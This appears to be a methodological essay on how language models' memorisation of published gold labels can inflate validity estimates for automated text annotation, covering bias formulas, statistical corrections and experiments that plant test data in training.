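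A model may also have learned how an event turned out. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 transcripts of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for the risks each firm would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also had a language model predict the winners of very close US House elections from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70% to 80% of the time, although such races should be close to a coin toss.

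Telling a model to disregard later events doesn't stop it from recalling them. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) asked GPT-4o whether quarterly US growth would be above or below its long-run average, and instructed it to use nothing from after 2010. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before that date and 98.0% after it. For quarters after its real knowledge cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there were only five of them.

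These are forecasting tasks, and most annotation is not forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues think that memorisation is probably not an issue when a model extracts information from a text, unless knowledge of the future would change the answer. Knowing about the financial crisis does not change whether a 2007 speech mentions mortgages, but it can change whether the speech seems to raise an important warning, because the importance may be obvious only in hindsight. The same problem can arise with codebook categories such as "credible threat" or "major event" if they are meant to reflect how people saw things at the time. The model would also lose the advantage of hindsight on texts about events after its cutoff, so a validation sample of older texts could overstate its accuracy on newer ones.

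### Whether a written explanation shows how the model got the label

Researchers can ask a model to justify each label, or use a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. For the benefits pledge, the model might write that the sentence promises more money for poor families, that the codebook puts expansions of social security under 504, and that the code is therefore 504. This explanation does not show that the model applied the rule, because the model could equally have recalled the code and then written the same explanation to justify it. When the gold label is correct, there is always a good argument for it, and a capable model can usually supply one.

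Lopez-Lira and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", a term from interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations. They report that Anthropic's researchers found mechanisms by which a model can start from a fixed conclusion and construct a plausible derivation for it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o does the same in its forecasts. Their experiments are good evidence that the model used remembered outcomes, but weaker evidence about its explanations, because their standard prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence rating.

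A language model generates each token from all the text before it, so steps written before the label can influence it. A memorised label can also influence the steps, and a reader can't tell from the finished text how much the steps and the memorised label each contributed to the final label.

Explanations are more useful for catching outside knowledge than for ruling it out. In one of Sarkar and Vafa's examples, Llama 2 was given a September 2019 call from the video-call company Zoom and listed the "COVID-19 pandemic" among the company's risks, which it could not have learned from the call. An annotation would be similarly revealing if its explanation named the dataset, a later event or a speaker whom the text doesn't identify. In the same answer about Zoom, Llama 2 also predicted more competition as companies shifted to remote work. That prediction is ambiguous, because an analyst might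 have guessed it in 2019, but the model could also have known it from 2020. An explanation with no suspicious details is very weak evidence about whether the model recalled the label.

### A difference of degree

Recall and reasoning arguably differ only in degree. Everything a model can do with a codebook comes from its training data, and the difference is in how specific the relevant data were. Suppose a party repeats a pledge word for word from its previous programme, and the model has seen the older sentence with its code. The model can then copy the answer without having seen the new item. Li and Fang had to remove exact matches from their test, which shows that such cases occur. If the new pledge changes two words, or ten, there is no obvious point at which copying becomes generalisation.

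The technical definitions don't supply such a point either. Zhang and colleagues drew on psychologists' distinction between episodic memory, of particular events, and semantic memory, of general knowledge, but their formula gives a continuous score. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, which counts a string as memorised only if the model recollects it better than the best general language learning would allow. A string can therefore be memorised under one definition and not the other.

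The target corpus usually has no gold labels that the model could have seen, so the researcher needs to know how often the model agrees with gold labels it has not seen, which is the second term in the counterfactual formula. The score on a validation sample whose labels the model has seen estimates the first term instead. To estimate the second, the researcher needs texts that resemble the target corpus but whose labels the model cannot have seen. They don't have to settle what reasoning is, or how much of any one answer came from memory.

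That last condition is hard to meet. Sarkar and Vafa recommend reporting results separately for periods inside and after a model's training window, but warn that a gap between the two may only mean that one period was harder to predict. A good score on unexposed texts also doesn't show that the model is measuring the right thing. Le Mens and Gallego had GPT-4 place 899 tweets that members of Congress had posted after its training cutoff, and compared the results with ratings they collected from crowd workers in November 2023. The best models agreed closely with the crowd. GPT-4 could not have been recalling those ratings, but it could have recognised from a tweet which party its author belonged to and placed it accordingly. Party recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the models' placements also tracked differences between tweets from the same party.

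## When exposure biases a validity estimate, and when it does not

How much recalled gold labels mislead a researcher depends on how many the model recalls in the validation sample and how many in the target corpus.

### The size of the bias

Suppose a model recalls the labels of a share s of the validation items and agrees with the gold labels on a proportion a₁ of them. On the other items, it agrees on a proportion a₀. Measured agreement is a weighted average of the two:

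measured agreement = s·a₁ + (1 − s)·a₀

With the invented values s = 0.4, a₁ = 0.98 and a₀ = 0.72, measured agreement is 0.392 + 0.432 = 0.824. If the target corpus is equally difficult and the model recalls none of its labels, agreement there is 0.72, so the validation score is too high by s·(a₁ − a₀) = 0.104.

The researcher sees only the 0.824, which fits many combinations. With a₁ fixed at 0.98, these are some of them:

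| Share of validation items recalled | Agreement on the other items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.824 |
| 0.1 | 0.807 |
| 0.2 | 0.785 |
| 0.4 | 0.720 |
| 0.6 | 0.590 |

Recalling a tenth of the items would hardly matter here, but recalling 60% would make a poor annotator look good. A model with a low score may still have recalled many of the items. If Li and Fang's best model, which scored 48%, had recalled a fifth of the manifesto codes, its agreement on the rest would have been about 36%.

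The formula is exact for accuracy, which is an average over items. It also works for sensitivity if s is the share of true positives that the model recalls. F1 and kappa don't average in this way, so they have to be recalculated from the table of counts.

The calculation also assumes that the recalled items are no easier or harder than the others. If the model would have agreed on a proportion b of them without having seen their labels, the bias is s·(a₁ − b), which is the average counterfactual memorisation over the whole sample. The bias shrinks to 0.032 if the recalled items were easy (b = 0.90) and grows to 0.192 if they were hard (b = 0.50). The same problem affects attempts to correct for contamination. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) compared methods for predicting which benchmark questions a model would get right. On MMLU, a test of general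 knowledge, one predictor had a bias of 0.003 when contamination was random, but about 0.2 for both the easy and the hard questions when contamination depended on difficulty.

Törnberg's objection, that the target texts may have been in the training data too, can be put into the same formula. If the model recalls labels in both places, then

overstatement = (share recalled in validation sample − share recalled in target corpus) × (a₁ − a₀)

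When the two shares are equal, the overstatement is zero, however large they are.

### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) give a general version of this result in *Large Language Models*. They assume only one thing about the model, that training turns a dataset into a fixed rule for answering prompts. They state their condition for forecasting, such as predicting from a bill's description whether it will pass. The condition also applies to annotation if the outcome is the gold label and the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for a match.

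The derivation has four steps:

1. The researcher calculates the model's average loss on the sampled texts. As the sample grows, this approaches the expected loss given the training data that the developer actually used.
2. The researcher wants the expected loss over the whole target population, without that condition.
3. Bayes' rule connects the two. Given the actual training data, the chance that a text is in the sample is its ordinary chance multiplied by a ratio. The ratio compares how probable the text's training status (in or out of the training data) is once we know that the researcher sampled it with how probable it was before.
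4. The two expected losses are therefore equal only if the ratio's departures from 1, weighted by the loss, cancel out.

In symbols, the condition is

E[ Σ Dᵣ · ( P(tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) / P(tᵣ) − 1 ) · ℓᵣ ] = 0

where Dᵣ is 1 if the researcher sampled text r and 0 otherwise, tᵣ is the text's actual training status, and ℓᵣ is the loss on it.

In an invented example, a developer trained a model on 40% of a corpus, labels included. The model agrees with the gold labels on 98% of those texts and 72% of the others, or 82.4% of the whole corpus. A researcher validates it on a published benchmark taken from the corpus, and 80% of the benchmark's texts were in the training data. The ratio that weights each text is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for texts in the training data and 0.2/0.6 = ⅓ for the others. Measured agreement is therefore 0.4 × 2 × 0.98 + 0.6 × ⅓ × 0.72 = 0.928, which is 0.104 too high. The overstatement formula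 gives the same error, (0.8 − 0.4) × (0.98 − 0.72) = 0.104.

Ludwig and colleagues interpret the condition as omitted-variable bias. If richer people take more vitamin pills and are also healthier for other reasons, researchers who leave out income may mistake its effects for those of the pills. Here the omitted variable is whether a text was in the training data. It biases the score only if exposed texts are over-represented in the sample and the model also does better or worse on them.

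### Why a random sample can be enough

Ludwig and colleagues argue that random sampling can remove this bias, just as randomisation deals with omitted variables in experiments. In their example, a researcher who has every economics paper published between 2000 and 2020 wants to predict citations from abstracts, and draws a random sample for the evaluation. The draw doesn't depend on what the developer trained on, so knowing that a paper was selected doesn't change the probability that it was in the training data. The ratio is therefore 1 for every paper, and the bias disappears, even if the developer trained on a large part of the corpus. They also found that GPT-4o could complete some congressional bill descriptions word for word, but by this argument that doesn't bias an evaluation on a random sample of those bills.

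The argument has several premises:

1. The researcher has the complete corpus and draws conclusions only about that corpus.
2. Chance decides which texts enter the sample, so convenience and the availability of labels play no part.
3. The researcher draws the sample before using the model.
4. Nothing about being in the sample has made a text, or its label, more likely to reach the model.

Ludwig and colleagues state the first three more or less directly, and the fourth is implicit in their condition. They also assume that whether one string is in the training data is independent of whether another is, which is doubtful because a crawler that copies a dataset usually copies all of it. But this assumption is unnecessary if the draw is random, because how the developer put the training set together doesn't matter when the draw is independent of the whole set.

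### Archived labels and future texts

The fourth premise usually fails when the gold labels come from an archive. Suppose that in 2019 a team drew 1,000 speeches at random from a corpus of 100,000, coded them by hand and posted the labels. A researcher now validates a new model on those 1,000 speeches. The draw was random, and it took place long before anyone used the model. The other 99,000 speeches may well have been in the training data as often as the coded ones, but only the coded ones had labels that could have been there too.

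If the model recalls 400 of the 1,000 labels, it recalls 40% of the validation sample but 0.4% of the corpus. With the agreement rates used above, the researcher measures agreement of 0.824 on the sample, while agreement over the corpus is 0.721. The team drew the sample at random, so it initially resembled the corpus, but publishing the labels allowed the model to memorise them for the sample alone.

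Ludwig and colleagues don't discuss this case, so this is an inference from their condition. Their framework treats a speech and the same speech followed by its code as two different strings. Their independence assumption implies that choosing the bare speech for evaluation is unrelated to whether the coded version was in the training data. This implication can't hold when the researcher chose the speech because it already had a code. An archive that covered the whole corpus would avoid the problem, but most cover only the elections, countries or outlets that an earlier project had money for, so the texts as well as the labels may differ from those in the rest of the corpus.

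Testing a model on a random sample of party programmes from 1945 to 2020 shows how well it labels programmes from that period, including any help it gets from knowing the parties and what happened next, but not how well it will label the programmes of 2027. Ludwig and colleagues treat past and future documents as different evaluation problems. For future documents, they recommend using models with fixed, published weights and testing them on documents published after those weights. They also point out that a researcher who evaluates a model on every text in a historical corpus can draw only descriptive conclusions about that corpus.

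### Correcting estimates with a validation sample

Most researchers annotate texts to estimate a quantity, such as the share of sentences about the environment or how that share differs between parties. Even when the labels are good, these estimates can be wrong if the model's errors are related to the variables being studied. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), 95% confidence intervals based on labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time. A validation sample can correct such estimates because it shows the size and direction of the model's errors.

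Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the simplest version. To estimate an average, the researcher takes the model's average over the large unlabelled corpus and subtracts its average error on the human-labelled sample:

corrected estimate = average model label in corpus − average of (model label − gold label) in sample

Suppose the model labels 38% of a corpus "environment", and the true share is 30%. On a representative sample with gold labels, the model's share exceeds the gold share by 0.08 on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.38 − 0.08 = 0.30. The method still works if the model is very inaccurate, though the confidence interval will be wider.

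Ludwig and colleagues do the same for a regression in which the label is the outcome. Their Proposition 3 gives the uncorrected coefficient as β = β* + λ. Here β* is the coefficient that human labels would produce, and λ is the coefficient from regressing the model's errors (model label minus human label) on the same explanatory variables. The researcher estimates β on the main sample and λ on the validation sample, then subtracts:

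corrected β = β̂ − λ̂

This formula has a plus sign in the paper's main text, which must be a misprint because it contradicts Proposition 3, the instruction just below the formula to "subtract", and the version in the appendix. In the environment example, adding the 0.08 would give 0.46 and double the error.

Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, adds a second, smaller model. It predicts the gold label from the language model's label and other information about the text. The researcher then builds a corrected outcome for each text:

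corrected outcome = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the smaller model's prediction and Y is the gold label. R is 1 if the text has a gold label and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher chose the text for human coding. If coders label 100 texts out of 10,000, π is 0.01, and each labelled text's error counts 100 times to stand in for the texts nobody checked. The correction works however biased the language model's labels are, as long as the researcher knows π and it is above zero for every text.

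These corrections work well when their assumptions hold. On one misinformation task, Egami and colleagues used labels that were 78% accurate. The uncorrected estimate of misinformation's prevalence was biased by 9 percentage points, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. Correcting the estimate with 100 gold labels removed nearly all the bias, and the intervals then contained the true value 96% of the time. Ludwig and colleagues simulated regressions on 5,000 congressional bills with 250 human labels. For GPT-5-nano, correction raised the median coverage of the 95% intervals from 78% to 93%.

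### How recalled labels spoil the correction

All three methods assume that the model's errors in the validation sample are typical of its errors in the corpus. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require a prediction rule that is independent of the data, for example one trained on other data. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, require a predictor chosen without reference to either sample, and name a pretrained language model as a leading example. A pretrained model meets this requirement only if the validation labels were not in its pretraining data.

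In the earlier example, the model labels 38% of the corpus's sentences "environment" and the true share is 30%. If the model recalls 40% of the validation labels without error and none of the labels in the corpus, its average error on the validation sample falls from 0.08 to 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048, and the corrected estimate is 0.38 − 0.048 = 0.332. In general, if the model recalls a share s of the validation labels and recall is unrelated to how hard the items are, the correction leaves a share s of the original bias in place. A model that had memorised every validation label would show no error, so the corrected estimate would still be 0.38. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe this extreme case for a predictor that fits its labels perfectly.

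The confidence interval also becomes too narrow, because the errors vary less. The table below assumes 1,000 validation texts and a corpus of 100,000. Without recall, the model wrongly assigns 13% of all texts to "environment" and misses another 5% that belong there.

| | Average error in sample | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, no labels recalled | 0.080 | 0.300 | 0.274 to 0.326 |
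| Corrected, 40% of labels recalled | 0.048 | 0.332 | 0.312 to 0.352 |
| Human labels only | – | 0.300 | 0.272 to 0.328 |

With recalled labels, the interval does not contain the true value and is the narrowest of the three. Measured accuracy rises from 82% to 89%, so the usual check would reassure the researcher. The estimate from human labels alone doesn't change, because it doesn't use the model. Comparing it with the corrected estimate is therefore an easy way to check for large discrepancies, although the two intervals overlap in this example.

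Design-based supervised learning does slightly better on the same numbers, at about 0.323, if the smaller model uses only the language model's label, but it fails for the same reason. Its proof requires that, among texts that the language model labelled the same way, those with gold labels do not differ on average from those without. If the language model has memorised the gold labels, an "environment" label is more likely to be right in the validation sample than elsewhere, even if the researcher knows π exactly.

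Cross-fitting is the standard statistical remedy for predictors trained on the data used to check them. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the researcher divides the labelled data into parts and trains the model several times, leaving out a different part each time. Each version then labels only the part it hasn't seen. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this prevents "label leakage", because the model that scores an item never learned from that item's label. To apply this to a closed model's pretraining, the developer would have to retrain the model for each part. Egami and colleagues cross-fit their smaller model, but that can't remove labels the language model has already learned. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also warns that leakage may still be a problem for cross-fitted methods.

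Exposure can also cause problems for methods that do without gold labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines labels from several models, but requires their errors to be independent after accounting for certain other variables. It names overlapping training data as one reason they might not be. If several models learned the same wrong label from the same archive, their agreement would look like evidence that the label was correct.

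Exposure does not necessarily invalidate published demonstrations of these methods. Ludwig and colleagues used congressional bills that already had human topic codes. Chernozhukov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 predict outcomes in a cash-transfer experiment whose results were public before the model's training, a limitation they acknowledge. Both teams drew the checking sample and the target data from the same pool, so any exposure should have affected both alike. The corrections therefore remain valid for those pools, but the gains in precision may be larger than a researcher would get on data that nobody had coded or published.

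### The case for ignoring the model's training history

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by drawing texts at random from the corpus they want to study and having people code them after the model's training has ended. The model can't have memorised labels that did not exist. Its training data may have included the texts, the codebook or information about each party's reputation, but this helps it equally, on average, in the sample and in the rest of the corpus. If an archive already covers part of the corpus, those texts will appear in the sample, on average, in proportion to their share of the corpus.

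The researcher therefore doesn't need to know what the developer trained on. They can estimate agreement on the whole corpus from agreement on the random sample, with ordinary sampling error. If the true agreement is 0.72, a random sample of 500 texts will usually give a figure between 0.68 and 0.76, which is precise enough to show that a score of 0.824 is misleading. The corrections described above also work. For someone who only wants one corpus labelled well, this fully resolves the worry about contamination, even with a closed model.

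A validity estimate applies to one corpus, one prompt and one version of a model. Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts changed from month to month without any announced update, so the researcher should have the model label the validation sample and the corpus in the same run. They also suggest using the validation sample to choose the model and prompt with the smallest bias. This is risky if the researcher then reports agreement on the same texts, because the chosen prompt may have done best on them partly by luck. Choosing the prompt on a separate sample avoids this.

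When a category is rare, a random sample must be large to include enough examples of it. If 1% of sentences belong to a category, 500 random sentences will contain about five examples, well short of the 20 to 30 that Törnberg advises. Egami and colleagues allow the researcher to oversample texts that the model assigned to the category, provided that the researcher knows each text's probability of selection and weights the analysis accordingly. This departs from the advice to draw the sample before using the model, but the weights correct for the oversampling. Overall agreement can also hide errors that matter for the research question. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined language models that label online conversations and found errors that created false patterns, such as escalation after someone uses the word "you". Agreement with human labels didn't reveal the problem, and correcting for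 the measured error rates didn't fix it. The paper recommends stratifying the validation sample by the structure under study.

New labels can still be wrong. Egami and colleagues note that their method is sensitive to errors in the gold standard, and human coders may make the same errors as the model. In *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the occupations of people with famous names when the text gave none, and human coders who recognise a name might do the same. Wang and Song add that random samples rarely contain enough such texts to reveal this error.

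According to *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), there is no formula for deciding when correcting an estimate is worth more than collecting additional expert labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* tested such corrections on 37 annotation tasks. The corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Part of that increase probably arises because the corrected intervals include uncertainty that uncorrected estimates leave out. In Ludwig and colleagues' simulations with 250 human labels, the corrected estimates were always more precise on average than estimates from the human labels alone. A researcher with a few hundred new labels can calculate both estimates and compare their intervals.

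## How much exposure raises scores

Researchers can't observe what share of the gold labels a closed model recalls, but they can train their own model with some test items in its training data, leave comparable items out, and measure the difference in score. The gains in these experiments range from nothing to more than 50 percentage points, depending mainly on how often the items appear, how large the model is and how much training follows.

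### Planted experiments from 2026

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and the newer Gemma 4 31B. Each of the 2,048 tasks is a database query (SQL) or a short Python program with one value missing, and the model chooses among four candidates. The right choice is arbitrary, so a model can learn it only from training. For each model and task type, Singh fine-tuned one version on the answers to half of the tasks and another on the answers to the other half, so every task has a score with exposure and a score without. Each answer appeared 64 times in the fine-tuning data, in two formats.

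| Model | Task type | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

Without exposure, the models guess. A model that recalled a share s of the answers and guessed the rest would gain 0.75 × s, so these gains correspond to recalling only about 4% to 14% of the answers. That is a small share after 64 repetitions, but the size of the effect also depends on settings that Singh fixed, such as how strongly the fine-tuned weights act on the model. Singh trained each version only once and warns that the results apply to exposure after pretraining, not to stray copies on the web.

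The gain survived when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when the tables and fields had new names (2.8 to 5.6 points). In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. They mixed 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, 5,000 competition maths problems with solutions, into the training data. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the score, but at about 100 copies it jumped to near the maximum. In contrast to Singh's result, the models did no better than uncontaminated ones when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

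The two studies' results probably differ because the model has to recall different things. In *LeakScale*, the answer is short, and every version of a task keeps an identifying key that the model saw beside it. In MATH, the model has to reproduce a whole solution. An annotation label is also short, but a sentence has no key except its own wording, so neither result establishes what would happen with a reworded sentence.

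Recall is also less robust for longer answers. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. For models trained on 316 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A three-digit code is shorter still, so its recall should be harder to disrupt.

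They also found that training on a single copy of the test text made most models better at predicting it than unlimited training on clean data would have, by their estimate. But one copy hardly changed the score.

### Earlier experiments, 2022 to 2025

Magar and Schwartz, who distinguish memorising labels from exploiting them, ran the planted experiment closest to annotation, which is also one of the oldest. They used sentences from film reviews with human sentiment labels. With 200 copies of the labelled data in a small pretraining corpus, they measured 60% memorisation and almost 40% exploitation. With 100 copies and more Wikipedia text, exploitation was far lower. For the smaller BERT model, it started at 2% to 6% and declined as they added clean text, while for the larger model it grew to between 2% and 4%. They found more memorisation on the five-level sentiment scale than on tasks with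 two or three labels, perhaps because the label was harder to work out from the text.

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch to compare exposure to texts alone with exposure to texts and labels. In question answering, F1 rose from 9.1 to 9.8 with the texts and to 11.5 with the texts and answers. In two-way sentiment classification, accuracy rose from 48% to 55% with the texts but only to 51% with the texts and labels. About 56% of the sentences were positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three models. The smaller gain with labels is therefore weak evidence about how label contamination affects models that can do the task.

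Jiang and colleagues also found that scores rose with the number of copies up to about ten and then declined, sometimes to below the starting point. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found no such decline in a larger experiment. They planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb known as "Chinchilla-optimal". These are the accuracies in percent:

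| Parameters | Questions not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

The gain from four copies grows from 6 to almost 16 points as the models get larger. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in machine translation. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and planted 1, 10 or 100 copies of test sentences with their reference translations. BLEU, which scores word overlap with the reference from 0 to 100, rose by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. Planting only the source sentences, or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects.

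Some of these gains could come from learning the task, since test items are also good practice material. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this by comparing the planted test set with the following year's, which they had not planted. The gain was up to 26 BLEU points larger on the planted set. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) controls for task learning by training a comparison model on other items from the same task. *CoreEval* (2025) also separates improved understanding of the task from exposure to the test set. Without this control, a planting experiment mixes the effect of label contamination with that of task contamination, and task contamination would help on the target corpus too.

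Kocyigit and colleagues planted source sentences and their translations as separate documents, and scores still rose more than with the translations alone. This result is relevant to datasets such as the Crowd Counting Consortium's, where labels and texts are on separate pages. But a translation has the same meaning as its source, which may help a model connect the two. The label "protest" fits thousands of articles, so connecting it to a particular one would be harder.

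### How much later training erases

Training on test items stops raising a model's scores on them if enough new text follows. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then trained it on fresh text for five more Chinchilla-optimal budgets. By the end, even questions planted 144 times gave no advantage. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, some of the advantage remained.

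They also added four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open-data model. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points on two of the benchmarks and no significant difference on the others. They could not repeat the experiment on the largest models, but estimated from published training settings that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

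This is reassuring if a crawler picked up a single copy of a dataset early in pretraining, but less so if copies are scattered through the training data, as they would be if several people had uploaded the dataset. Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues both found that evenly spread copies had the largest lasting effect. Timing also matters, but the findings conflict. In the translation experiment, late exposure left a larger final effect than early exposure, whereas Magar and Schwartz found the most exploitation after early exposure. Their training procedure made smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end, which may explain part of the difference.

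Models are trained on fine-tuning collections and users' queries after most or all of their pretraining, so little new text follows to erase what they memorise. Further training of another kind may still reduce this memorisation. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training set, and the models that had been trained on more than ten copies of the test set became worse at predicting it.

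### Estimates from overlap and from release dates

Planting is impossible in a model that somebody else has already trained. If the training data are available, researchers can instead compare test items that overlap with them and items that don't. A team led by a different Singh did this on a large scale. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define the estimated performance gain as

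estimated gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items without substantial overlap

This equals the share of overlapping items times the difference in accuracy between the two groups, so it has the same form as the bias s·(a₁ − a₀) in the previous section.

One study estimated how much contamination raised the scores of seven open-weight models on 13 benchmarks. For the largest model, Llama 65B, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval (a programming test), 25 on BIG-bench Hard, and at least 10 on three others. For the smaller Pythia models, gains were mostly between 2 and 8 points. On two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, up to about half of the items overlapped with the training data, but the overlap made no measurable difference to scores.

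These figures are correlations, and an item whose wording appears elsewhere on the web may be easier because its topic is familiar. Singh and colleagues also chose the definition and threshold of overlap that gave the statistically strongest gain for each model and benchmark, because they assumed that real contamination raises scores. This choice makes them less likely to miss an effect but probably exaggerates its size.

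Comparing "clean" and "dirty" questions can also understate the effect of exposure. Jiang and colleagues applied the overlap categories from Meta's Llama 2 report to a model they had deliberately trained on every test question. The model scored 9.9 on "clean" questions and 10.2 on "dirty" ones, which would suggest almost no effect, although training on the questions had raised its overall score by more than 2 points. When all the items are in the training data, there is no clean group to compare with.

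Other comparisons find no advantage, but they have similar limitations. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) compared accuracy on memorised and non-memorised multiple-choice questions, and its result contradicts the assumption that memorisation directly raises scores. However, the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found no link between exposure and the models' robustness on a classification task, in which they decided whether one sentence follows from another. It searched only for exact matches for a few strings per item, in the training data of an earlier version of the model.

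Researchers can look for contamination without access to training data by comparing a model's scores on datasets released before and after that data was collected. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) tested 12 models from the GPT-3 era on 16 classification datasets, including sentiment in political news. It counted how often a model beat the majority baseline, the accuracy from always giving the most common label. Models did so significantly more often on the earlier datasets than on the later ones. In 51 cases, the dataset came later and the model produced no examples of the task when asked. The model significantly beat the baseline in only one of these cases.

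Li and Flanigan tested whether newer datasets are harder. When they left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, the accuracy of conventionally fine-tuned models on the rest was unrelated to release year. A later release date doesn't guarantee that a dataset is uncontaminated. The GPT-3 models did well on a dataset of US central bank statements released after their training cutoff, but its creators had tried it on GPT-3 before releasing it.

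The "one in 51" figure has two further problems. First, by Li and Flanigan's dates, the four models with the oldest training data account for half of the later-dataset cases but only about a quarter of the earlier ones, so weak models are over-represented where scores were low. This can't explain the significant difference they also found within models. Second, the five cases they excluded all came from the later, stronger GPT-3 models. They treated any plausible example of the task as a sign of contamination, but a capable model might write one from the task's description alone.

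Their inspection of fine-tuning data is also hard to interpret. Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the first Llama, had seen eight examples of a sentiment task and gained 14.6 points on it, but it gained 24.2 points on another task for which they found no examples.

Li and Flanigan's claim that models rarely beat the baseline on clean classification tasks no longer holds. In the same year, Le Mens and Gallego found that GPT-4 agreed closely with crowd workers on the ideology of tweets posted after its training cutoff. Li and Flanigan's results are still a warning that old public datasets can inflate a model's scores, but they measure task contamination and label contamination together.

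### What carries over to annotation

Little of this evidence concerns annotation directly. Among the experiments that planted examples in the training data, only those by Magar and Schwartz and by Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on classifying human-labelled texts, using models of at most about 345 million parameters. The evidence from larger models comes from multiple-choice questions, translation and artificial lookup tasks, and the overlap estimates come mostly from question answering, code and maths. None of the experiments with planted data gave the model a codebook.

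The most useful adjustment is for how well the model would do without exposure, because a model that already scores well has less room to improve. Most of the planted experiments began with models that were guessing or doing little better. If a model recalls 40% of the labels perfectly, and these are no easier or harder than the rest, agreement of 0.95 rises only to 0.97, while agreement of 0.48, the best result in Li and Fang's manifesto test, would rise to 0.69. In Bordt and colleagues' largest model, four copies closed about a third of the gap between its original accuracy and 100%. At that rate, an annotator with a true agreement of 0.90 would rise to about 0.93. This is a rough extrapolation from a small model, and later training could reduce the gain.

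The effect of short texts and few categories on recall is less clear. A one-word label is easier to store and reproduce than a long solution, but a short text gives the model less to recognise the text by. *The Fault in our Stars* (2024) summarises earlier research as showing that models are less likely to memorise short tasks such as sentiment analysis than longer ones such as summarisation. With two categories, a model gets many labels right by chance, so recall changes fewer of its answers.

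Memorisation can inflate scores more when the gold labels contain errors. Suppose 15% of the gold labels are wrong. A model that coded every text correctly would reach an agreement of 0.85, but one that had memorised all the labels would reach 1.00. The texts with wrong labels are therefore worth examining separately.

### Agreement with wrong gold labels

A model is much less likely to have reached a label by applying the codebook if the label repeats a careless coder's mistake than if it is correct. *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers* (2021) uses an extreme version of this logic, replacing the labels of sentence pairs with random ones so that a model can beat chance on its training items only by memorising them.

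In an annotation study, the researcher would have several trained coders relabel part of the validation sample without seeing the published labels, and then pick out the texts where the coders agree on a different label. Suppose there are 100 such texts, and that an unexposed model would give the published wrong label for 15 of them because the two categories are easy to confuse. If the model has memorised 40% of the labels, it will give the wrong label for 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 49% of these texts, an increase of 34 points. On correctly labelled texts where it would have reached 80% anyway, the same amount of recall adds only 8 points. The share recalled can be estimated as

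s = (observed agreement with wrong labels − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which gives (0.49 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 0.40.

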